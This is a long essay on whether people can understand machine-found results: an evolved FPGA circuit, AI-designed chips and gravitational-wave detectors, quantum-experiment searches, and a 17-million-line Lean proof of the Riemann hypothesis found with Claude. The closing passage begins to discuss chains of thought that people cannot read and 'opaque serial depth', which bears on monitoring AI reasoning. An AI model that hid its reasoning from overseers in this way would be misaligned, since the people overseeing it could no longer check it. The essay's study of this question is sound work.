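A neural network is hard to explain partly because no person chose its parts, and the same is true of some physical devices. Engineers can have a computer try huge numbers of arrangements and keep the ones that perform best, without deciding what each part is for. But physicists know the laws these devices obey, and a simulator can often calculate what a device will do, so it isn't obvious what remains to understand.

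Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, took their criterion for understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. On this account, scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, meaning one whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands a pendulum clock knows that a longer pendulum will make it run slow. A simulator can give an exact figure for any clock, but a person who has only the simulator must run it again after every change. As with metformin, a design can be useful long before anyone understands it in this sense.

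### A circuit that needed unconnected cells

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that a computer designed by trial and error on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves it would have to time, and many people thought the task was impossible.

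The design program, a genetic algorithm, started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one into the chip, fed in ten half-second tones, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. It kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining parts of high-scoring strings and flipping a few bits at random. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. By about generation 4,100, the best one did it perfectly. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

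Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed. A program held randomly chosen cells at a constant value and undid the change whenever performance suffered. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of these had no chain of connections leading to the circuit's output, so according to the circuit diagram they could not have affected it. Yet holding one of them constant made the circuit perform much worse, even though that cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that such cells influence their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

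Other parts of the behaviour were easier to explain. The circuit relied on the continuous voltages and natural delays of its transistors, rather than using its cells as logic gates that switch between 0 and 1. Those delays depend on temperature, so the circuit began to make mistakes when the chip was much hotter or colder than during the run. But Thompson's analysis did not explain how 32 fast cells could time such slow waves.

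Knowing the physics was of limited help here. A simulator that treated the cells as logic gates would show the unconnected cells having no effect. Thompson points out that designing such a circuit on paper would require equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. Engineers normally avoid this work by building circuits from separate parts, but nothing required the genetic algorithm to do so.

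Some of what remains unexplained may also be specific to one piece of silicon rather than a general design principle. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. A different member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

### Wireless chips with random-looking layouts

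Wireless chips contain metal structures, such as antennas and signal splitters, that guide electromagnetic waves. Designers usually start from a familiar arrangement of parts and adjust it until it has the right scattering parameters, which describe how much of a signal entering at one point comes out at each of the others. According to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, this process involves slow trial runs or expert experience.

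Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton University did not use the familiar arrangements. *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, by Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, describes the same kind of method for antennas. The method divides a surface into small elements that can form almost any shape, partly to find "non-intuitive designs" that might outperform the usual templates. Even a grid of 16 by 16 squares, each either metal or empty, allows 2²⁵⁶ layouts, or about 10⁷⁷.

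Calculating the electromagnetic fields for each candidate layout would take too long, so the Princeton researchers trained a neural network to predict how it would behave. A genetic algorithm then starts from random layouts and refines them (James, 2025). The team described the resulting chips in *Nature Communications* in 2024. The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* reports that they were often more efficient than existing chips. Sengupta calls the performance "previously unachievable" and says of the layouts, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

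The equations of electromagnetism still apply to these layouts, and a simulator can calculate the field at every point. But engineers don't understand how the shape of a layout produces its function. They know roughly what happens if they lengthen a particular strip of metal in a conventional design, but in a random-looking one they can find out only by running the simulator or the neural network again.

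Sengupta's remark describes how the layouts look to an experienced designer. Repeated failures to explain them would be stronger evidence. There may also be little to explain. If many layouts would meet the same specification, the search stops at one of them, and a given square may be metal only because of where the search began. Engineers could test this by generating many layouts for one specification and looking for what they share. Newer methods may make this easier. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) applies diffusion, a technique behind many image generators, to the design of radio components.

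### Detectors for gravitational waves

Physicists have made this kind of comparison for a much larger instrument, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO). In each of its two detectors in the United States, laser beams bounce along two arms 4 kilometres long. A passing gravitational wave, a ripple in space from an event such as a black hole collision, changes the length of an arm by less than the width of a proton. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025) describes a computer search for better layouts.

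To estimate how many layouts there are, they counted the ways to place mirrors and beam splitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam) in the path of one laser. With n beam splitters and m mirrors, the number is:

2ⁿ × [1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 1)] × C(3n + m, m)

Each beam splitter can face either of two ways, which gives the factor 2ⁿ. It also adds two places where the next one can go, so successive beam splitters have 1, 3, 5 and so on possible positions. The last factor is the number of ways to distribute the mirrors among the 3n + 1 stretches of beam. One beam splitter and two mirrors allow 2 × 1 × 10 = 20 layouts. There are 225 layouts with three elements and more than a billion with eight, not counting those in which light travels in a ring. Each layout also has adjustable quantities, such as the distances between mirrors. Caltech Experimental Gravity, the group behind the project,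 estimates on its website (*Generative Optical Design*) that people have explored about ten fundamentally different layouts in 60 years.

Krenn and colleagues built a single template that contains a vast number of layouts, so they didn't have to try them one at a time. The template is a grid of cells, each usually with a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so changing the mirrors' settings can gradually turn one layout into another. A grid of three by three cells has up to 187 adjustable numbers. Their program, Urania, ran 1,000 searches in parallel, each making small changes that improved the detector's simulated sensitivity. It also removed parts that made no difference. The project took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

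The team used Voyager, a next-generation LIGO design, as the baseline. A computer first optimised Voyager's settings for each target, so any further gain had to come from a better layout. Urania found more than 50 layouts that outperformed this baseline.

| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose detector | 20–5,000 | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 2.2 times |
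| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 5.3 times |

These are the largest gains, and the averages are lower. For supernovae, the best design is 1.6 times as sensitive on average. For neutron-star mergers, the best design is 4.1 times as sensitive on average and could observe about 69 times as many events, because the volume of space a detector can survey grows with the cube of its range. All these figures come from simulations. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari, who once led the team that optimised LIGO, gives a more modest estimate: LIGO's sensitivity would have been 10–15% better if these insights had been available when it was built.

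Adhikari describes the first designs as "not comprehensible by people", with no symmetry or beauty. Even after cleaning them up, the team took months to work out why one design sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the detector. The ring probably relied on a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had pursued in an experiment. So in this case, the team was missing background knowledge that already existed.

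Krenn and colleagues explain three designs in detail. Like most of the designs they examined, these feed two lasers into the instrument separately instead of splitting one laser between the arms. The general-purpose design needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager needs a single 152-watt one. In the supernova design, light pushes on mirrors that weigh only 10 grams, and their movement amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. The team recognised this as a generalisation of the "optical spring", a known effect in which light pressure acts on a mirror like a spring.

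The design for neutron-star mergers was the least intuitive, and the team gave up half its sensitivity to get a simpler version. Their explanation covers the simpler version, so it may leave out whatever made the original twice as sensitive. The other designs are in a public collection, the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo, which the team hopes other physicists will study. The paper does not report any design that people seriously tried and failed to explain, but it discusses too few to show that all of them could be explained.

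The lack of an explanation matters in practice even when the simulator is accurate, because a search can exploit whatever the simulator or the score leaves out. Urania evaluated each design at 100 frequencies. With fewer, it produced useless detectors that were sensitive only at the exact frequencies tested. The simplified designs also had unacceptable thermal noise, which the search had not accounted for, so the team had to optimise them again with longer distances between mirrors. Understanding can also help with verification, because physicists who know why a design works can check whether that reason will still hold in a real instrument.

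### Making the search produce readable designs

Krenn had met the same problem in quantum optics, where computers search for arrangements of light sources and other parts that produce photons in a particular quantum state. According to Scientific American, it took days or even weeks to understand what his first program, MELVIN, had found. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, recall that around 2019 Krenn's group realised they could not make designs easier to understand without first defining understanding. Following de Regt's account, they aimed for solutions that people could apply elsewhere without a full computation.

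Their next program, Theseus, describes an experiment as a graph (a set of points joined by lines) and removes every line that isn't needed to produce the result. The researchers could usually understand its designs immediately. When it solved a problem for photons with two possible values, they saw why the solution worked and extended it themselves to photons with more values.

A readable design can still be surprising. The physicist Sören Arlt used a later version to look for a way to put two photons that had never interacted into a single shared quantum state, known as entanglement. The result looked nothing like the method physicists had known since 1993, and Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he "was convinced that it must be wrong". The design was simpler than the known method because it used an idea from a separate area, multiphoton interference. A mathematical analysis confirmed the design,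 and in December 2024 a team in China reported that they had built the experiment and it worked.

*Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (Arlt, Duan and colleagues, 2024) went further by searching for rules instead of individual designs. It compares this to drawing polygons. A program that repeats "draw a line, then turn left by 360/N degrees" N times can draw any regular polygon, and a reader can see the pattern in the code. In "meta-design", a language model writes a program like this for a whole family of quantum experiments, where N sets the number of photons.

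It is easy to calculate the state an experiment produces but hard to find an experiment that produces a given state. So Arlt and colleagues generated 56 million random programs, ran each one for the three smallest values of N, and calculated the resulting states. They then trained a model to write the program when given the three states.

They tested the model on 20 families of states that interest physicists. For six (30%), it wrote a program that kept giving the right experiments beyond the three sizes in the input. Physicists had already solved four of those six, so the model solved two of the 16 families with no known solution (12.5%). For another six, the program matched the three given states but then departed from the family's pattern, which can happen because any three examples fit more than one rule. For the remaining eight, it failed to match all three. These figures may understate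 the model's ability, because some families may have no solution with the equipment allowed.

One of the two new solutions produces states in which no two neighbouring particles both point "up". The program adds the same block of parts each time N increases, so a physicist can read off the next experiment without another search. It correctly predicts new cases, at least for the sizes Arlt and colleagues checked, up to N = 4. But it doesn't show why the block works, so the physicist still has to work that out. The method also needs a family of problems whose solutions share a pattern. Arlt and colleagues suggest applying it to gravitational-wave detectors, but a single detector or antenna has no series of smaller and larger versions to learn from.

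### Designs that come with reasons

Language models can also give reasons for a design in words. *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026) documents a long dialogue in which a physicist asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to propose detectors for a future particle collider and justify each part. They then went through the parts one by one, revising the design. Claude could not search the web, so the physicist had to tell it about recent developments.

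A reader can question each of those reasons, although they may not be what led to the model's choices. A layout from Urania comes with no reasons to question. This difference is probably due to where the designs started. Claude was trained on human writing, so it could begin with parts and purposes that physicists already discuss. Urania started with only a template, a simulator and a score. Neither Urania nor the genetic algorithm that produced Thompson's circuit had a theory of its design to pass on, so people had to form the first explanation of why each device worked.

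In a 2022 paper, Krenn and colleagues call this use of computers a "resource of inspiration", because people still do the understanding. They reserve the term "agent of understanding" for a machine that can recognise the consequences of a theory without exact calculation and use them in a new context, or that can transfer its understanding to a human expert. In their test for the second ability, a machine would teach a theory to a student, and a referee would then question each of them separately. The machine would pass if the referee could not distinguish between the quality of its explanations and the student's. The researchers knew of no system that qualified as an agent of understanding at the time.

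Krenn and Champion now think that it is hard to say what "without exact calculation" means for a computer program, and that researchers cannot run the teaching test on a large scale. They want a measure of understanding that a computer could calculate, so that a search could optimize for it directly, but they do not yet have one.

The searches are also getting faster. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2025) uses neural networks to reduce the reliance on slow simulators. New designs could then accumulate faster than physicists can explain them, much as Tao expects proofs to be produced faster than people can check them.

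## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, and said he did not fully understand it. The proof, which he had found with Claude, consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day, independent specialists confirmed that it was correct. The computer check removed almost all doubt about the result, so mathematicians could concentrate on understanding it, whereas physicists who study a machine-designed detector still have to consider whether the simulator left something out.

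### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are divisible only by 1 and themselves. They become rarer as numbers get larger, but in no obvious pattern. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many there are below any given number. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and Gauss's formula gives about 78,627, which is 129 too many (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*).

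The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that this error always stays small. For any x above 2,657, it guarantees that:

error < √x × ln x / 8π

For one million, that allows an error of about 550.

Riemann connected the primes to the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, so the function contains information about all of them. The number s can be complex, which means it has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum has a finite value only when the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all those other points have a real part of 1/2.

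Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the count of primes up to x, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. A zero with real part 0.9 would sometimes cause errors of around x^0.9. When x is 10¹⁰⁰, such an error would be around 10⁹⁰, compared with roughly 10⁵⁰ if the hypothesis is true.

Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. These functions describe the primes in evenly spaced sequences of numbers, such as those ending in 7.

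### What a Lean check establishes

A Lean proof consists of a precise statement of the theorem and the steps that establish it. A small program called the kernel checks the proof. The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

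Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means, so a proof could pass every check and still prove something easier. In this case, people had written the statement before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, along with a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's code proves that statement, so neither he nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

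On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, a nonprofit that develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative certified that the statement and the proof were correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities had run several independent checkers. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The communities ran the checks on an inert export of the code, so that nothing malicious in the original files could interfere.

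HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes in detail how Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked the proof himself. He compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and found that it used only Lean's three standard axioms. One checking program accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, and another did so in just over three minutes.

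### Seventeen million lines

The work took about six weeks. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that every zero has a real part below some fixed number less than 1. According to Alpöge's four-page note, his own effort began the same day, the main breakthrough came on 15 November, and the proof of the generalised hypothesis followed on 16 November.

Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. In a footnote, Alpöge warned that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

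The code was 17,374,215 lines long. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that this was seven times the size of Mathlib and that only one file contained comments. Alpöge did not release a version in ordinary mathematical language. He said that version was more than 250,000 pages long and called it "slop", and news outlets around the world repeated the figure. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November he said the page count had been a joke and apologised for the reaction. He also admitted that the code was "full of garbage".

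The joke affected later estimates too. ITHome used the ratio of lines to pages to calculate that a shortened version of the code would fill fewer than 1,300 pages, a figure with no real basis.

### How the proof became shorter

Volunteers quickly started a project called rh-trim to check, map and shrink the code. ITHome reports that they found the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it. The rest develops the mathematics that the argument needs, including large, established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. The volunteers then used automatic tools to delete everything that the final theorem doesn't rely on. This removed only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

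Nearly every line was therefore necessary to the proof as Claude had written it, though a different proof of the theorem might not need them all. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released two rewritten versions in a repository called grh-lean. heise online's *Riemann hypothesis* gives their full lengths, including comments and blank lines.

| Version | Lines of code | With comments and blank lines |
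|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 17.4 million |
| Original after automatic trimming | – | about 16 million |
| Readable rewrite | 300,000 | 477,000 |
| Compact rewrite | 76,000 | 113,000 |

The compact version is about 150 times shorter than the original, a reduction of about 99.35% when all lines in both are counted. News reports often gave the reduction as 99.6%, which compares every line of the original with only the code in the compact version.

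Sernau described part of the method. Lean code packs ideas into definitions and spreads them over many files, which hides repetition between distant parts of a proof. Sernau unpacked the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplified it, and packed it up again. Some parts needed new arguments, one of which removed all the material related to Vandiver's conjecture, another problem in number theory. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while Sernau and colleagues mostly gave direction and advice.

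The compact version may still be much longer than necessary. ITHome quotes a developer who had finished about 70% of a rival version in 35,000 lines, using an OpenAI model on a $100 subscription. At that rate, the whole proof would take 50,000 lines. These counts exclude Mathlib, which the proofs rely on and which has roughly 2.5 million lines.

### Accounts for human readers

A short Lean proof can still be very hard to read, and the readable version is four times as long as the compact one, so several mathematicians set out to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed Claude and two other AI systems in writing a 265-page explanation of the original proof, which he published and followed with a 45-page outline of the shortened one. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) also lists a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of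 Arizona State University that specifies which steps it takes on trust. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* adds a 1,155-page version by Bartosz Naskręcki and a 1,687-page one from a project called rh-lean-roadmap. Naskręcki also built an interactive atlas that links the argument to the code line by line.

These lengths vary so much because the accounts cover different amounts of the proof. In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, Siniša Slijepčević of the University of Zagreb says that at least ten accounts of the basic ideas appeared within 24 hours of the announcement but covered only the top 15–20% of the proof. The hard part was constructing one complicated object, the "theta tower", which he compares to a very deep hole that people had to dig layer by layer. His team spent four days on it with several dozen AI agents. Mathematicians sent hundreds of prompts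 to keep the agents from getting lost in the messy original.

By early December, Slijepčević thought the key elements were well understood. He said a professional mathematician could read and check the whole proof, but would probably need several years. According to Root.cz, no independent person had reviewed any of the long accounts in full as of the end of November. AI systems did much of the writing, and the prose can contain mistakes that Lean's kernel won't catch because it checks only the code.

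### The main idea

The proof develops an old type of argument that compares how divisible a number is with how large it is. A whole number that is divisible by 1,000 must be at least 1,000, unless it is zero. In the 1850s Pafnuty Chebyshev used this fact to limit how many primes there can be. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 objects from 20. This number is divisible by every prime between 10 and 20, so the product of those primes (11 × 13 × 17 × 19 = 46,189) cannot exceed it. In general, the number of ways to choose n objects from 2n is divisible by every prime between n and 2n but is always less than 4ⁿ, which limits how many primes can be in that range. This limit is far too loose to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

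Alpöge describes the new argument as a descendant of one by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov. The Riemann hypothesis has a counterpart about the number of points on certain curves, and in 1969 Stepanov found an elementary proof of it for one class of curves. The method needs a polynomial that is zero at each of the N points on the curve. It also needs each zero to have a high multiplicity M, which means that the polynomial counts it as M zeros in one place. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros in total, so:

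N × M ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d / M

A polynomial with a low degree and a high multiplicity gives a tight limit on the number of points.

It is hard to do the same with whole numbers, because multiplicity involves differentiation and there is no obvious way to differentiate a number such as 12. As a substitute, Alpöge and Claude use theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. They perform m lifts in a row, and each one adds divisibility, much as a higher multiplicity would.

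The proof then estimates the size of a large family of these functions in two ways. Let R be the error in a sum over primes, which is the quantity that the proof has to limit, and let H be the main part of the family's size. In simplified form:

size ≤ H − m × R + errors

size ≥ H − errors

The upper estimate holds because the functions are so divisible and because shifted copies of them fill nearly the whole space. The lower estimate is a version in many dimensions of the fact that a non-zero whole number is at least 1. When the two are combined, H cancels out, so nobody needs to calculate it. What remains is a limit on R:

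m × R ≤ errors

A longer chain of lifts gives a tighter limit, but it also makes the errors larger. As a toy example, suppose the errors add up to x + m², so that R ≤ x/m + m. If x is one million, chains of 10 and 100,000 lifts both give a limit of 100,010, while a chain of 1,000 gives 2,000, the lowest possible. The best length is √x, which gives a limit of about √x, the size of error that the Riemann hypothesis requires. Claude suggested this length. A known theorem completes the proof by showing that any zero off the line would make the prime sum break the limit.

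Rubinstein's outline explains the basic argument in 15 steps, and Root.cz also identifies the conflict between high divisibility and limited size as a central idea. This much fits in a few pages, but most of the proof is spent constructing the chain and controlling the errors.

### What made the proof hard to understand

All four reasons why people may fail to understand machine reasoning could have applied here, and two weeks of work separated them fairly well.

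Most of the original proof was redundant. If an argument can be shortened by a factor of 150 and still prove the same theorems, the length of its first version is weak evidence of how complicated the theorem is. Automatic trimming failed because the redundancy was in how Claude had arranged the argument, so removing it required a person or an AI system to find better ways to prove the results.

The remaining length is manageable. At ten seconds per line, someone reading eight hours a day would need about 24 working years to get through the original code, but only five or six weeks for the code in the compact version. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, describes the "de Bruijn factor", the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version. If the factor were 4, which is typical of some older formal proofs, the compact version would correspond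 to roughly 19,000 lines of ordinary mathematics, or nearly 500 pages. In WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London gave a consistent estimate, that mathematicians could get a readable version below 10,000 pages, and perhaps below 1,000.

If the lines can be read in five or six weeks, most of the several years that Slijepčević expects must be spent learning what they mean. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof contains basically all the number theory of the past 50 years, in every branch of the subject. Terence Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of conjectures and theorems that links number theory to symmetry. Probably nobody understands all of these theories, though each has people who understand it. The rewriting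 did little to help with this. The expositions help by identifying which theory each step needs, so that specialists can divide the work. The Zagreb team, for example, recognised results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, that the code uses without naming them.

It is harder to say how much of the difficulty comes from new ideas. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis used many things that people had "toyed with" but never put together. At first glance, he thought the new proof had "completely different ingredients". His Oxford colleague James Maynard said it was too early to know how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. In March, according to Understanding AI, Tao told an interviewer that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new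 connection between separate areas. The accounts so far seem to fit a new connection better. Stepanov's method and theta lifts are both decades old, and the surprise is the use of long chains of one to imitate the other. But most of the valuable ideas may be in the theta tower, which people have only begun to study.

None of these accounts describes a concept that specialists tried and failed to learn. Two weeks is a short time, so this is weak evidence that humans can understand every idea in the proof. But it is better evidence than anyone had on 20 November, when they could see only 17 million lines of code.

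### Other computer proofs

Long before this proof, mathematicians had accepted others that nobody could read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and checked them all by computer. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved a problem about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 that satisfy a² + b² = c². Their 200-terabyte proof showed that every whole number up to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue without any triple being all one colour, but that this is impossible up to 7,825.

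Both times, people understood why checking the cases would be enough. The computer's part was a long list of checks, like an endgame tablebase, and there may be no short reason why every case works out. Alpöge's code mostly develops theory instead, which helps explain why it could shrink so much and why mathematicians expect to learn from it.

Other AI proofs have been much easier to follow. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem. The decades-old problem is whether every operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude built a counterexample, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network, in time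 proportional to the network's size. An OpenAI model had supplied the main ideas, which the three computer scientists verified, simplified and clarified before publication.

An AI proof of a famous problem can be short, and people can often make a rough one readable before they publish it. Anthropic had done something similar in August 2026, when Claude found a smaller result about the zeta function. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote it up as a paper, and Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician examined how it related to earlier work.

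### Whether a proof without an explanation is enough

Several mathematicians thought that Alpöge should have done the same with the Riemann hypothesis. In a New York Times report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called the release "garbled" and wanted an intelligible account first. It also quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all".

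Tao made a similar complaint in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. He said that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing" from the result and compared the approach to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren. The comparison seems too pessimistic, because mined land is hard to restore but anyone can still study the proof. It does fit the effect on motivation, since people may be less willing to spend years developing ideas for a problem once somebody has solved it.

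Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge. He compared him to someone who finds the proof in a library of every possible book and takes it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense. "Now the work on RH can begin," Calegari wrote. What happened over the following days partly supports him, because outsiders needed the code to write their accounts. But the outsiders also spent a lot of effort on a version that Anthropic replaced within five days.

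Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, said that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Almost everyone already believed the hypothesis, and mathematicians had built a large body of work on the assumption that it was true, so they wanted a proof mainly to learn why it was true. Maynard still thinks the proof could be among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it.

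A rival proof, written for people to read, shows the opposite problem. An expert could follow it well enough to find it convincing, but it did not establish the result. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, an independent mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, released a 940-page draft that he had written without AI over almost 12 years, warning that it was not ready to share. Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, considered it credible and without major gaps. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

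### Rewarding the digestion of proofs

Tao had already proposed a response to this kind of situation in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Journals and prizes date from a time when proofs were scarce, so he wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for "proof digestion". This covers explaining, refereeing and publishing a proof, and also what he calls canonicalization, when a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted by McBurnett). Tao considers canonicalization the most valuable part of the process.

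The Riemann proof has been through some of these stages. Rubinstein and others have explained parts of it, and Sernau's version is better than the first. But Slijepčević says mathematicians agree that it is not a "proof from the Book", their term for a proof so elegant that it reveals why the theorem is true. He believes one exists. Several elegant partial proofs lack only one or two pieces, and he hopes to fill those gaps with ideas from Claude's argument.

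Existing rewards don't encourage this work. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists the main conditions as publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. General acceptance used to mean that experts had followed the argument, but it can now come from a computer check in a day.

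Tao's proposal also has a difficulty, because AI systems are doing much of the digestion too. Claude rewrote its own proof and drafted several of the accounts. Tao describes AI's record on exposition as "decidedly mixed", partly because it tends to hurry past the interesting points. If AI gets better at exposition, a prize for the best exposition might go to whoever has the most computing power, just as a prize for the first proof might. It would make more sense to reward people for what they can do with a proof, such as teaching it or applying its method to a new problem.

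Even then, we would need to find out who or what understood the method. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the Riemann proof to the zeta functions of many other number systems, assuming that three published theorems hold in the form it used. This shows that the method works in a new setting, but not that any person at Axiom understands it, because an AI system could have adapted the argument, just as Claude found the original.

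The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests testing whether a method comes to seem natural to people. An unfamiliar step often looks like a trick that nobody could have thought of. If mathematicians later absorb it, they can see what would have led someone to try it.

This can take decades. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini gave a nearly complete, 500-page proof that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, and most mathematicians ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824. Around 1940 André Weil used deep methods from algebraic geometry to prove the version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves. Stepanov's elementary argument came almost 30 years later.

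One step of the new proof may already pass Gowers's test. Alpöge reported that Claude had suggested a chain of √x lifts. He expected the idea to astonish other mathematicians, then added, "And yet, what else could it be?" The theta tower seems much less natural, since the Zagreb team needed four days and dozens of AI agents just to write down how it works.

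## Reasoning text and agent languages that people cannot read

Mathematicians could shorten and explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because the whole proof was written as code in a language with fixed rules. A language model's chain of thought has no such rules. It is still mostly ordinary English, but some models have produced passages that nobody could follow.

### Why chains of thought are readable

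A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing, which includes people thinking aloud about problems, so the model can imitate them. It also needs somewhere to put its intermediate results, because a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers (probably around 100 in the largest models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*) before it outputs each token. If a problem takes more steps than those layers can perform, the model has to spread the work over many tokens and read each one back before producing the next.

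Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps, such as text. Any longer computation has to pass through the chain of thought.

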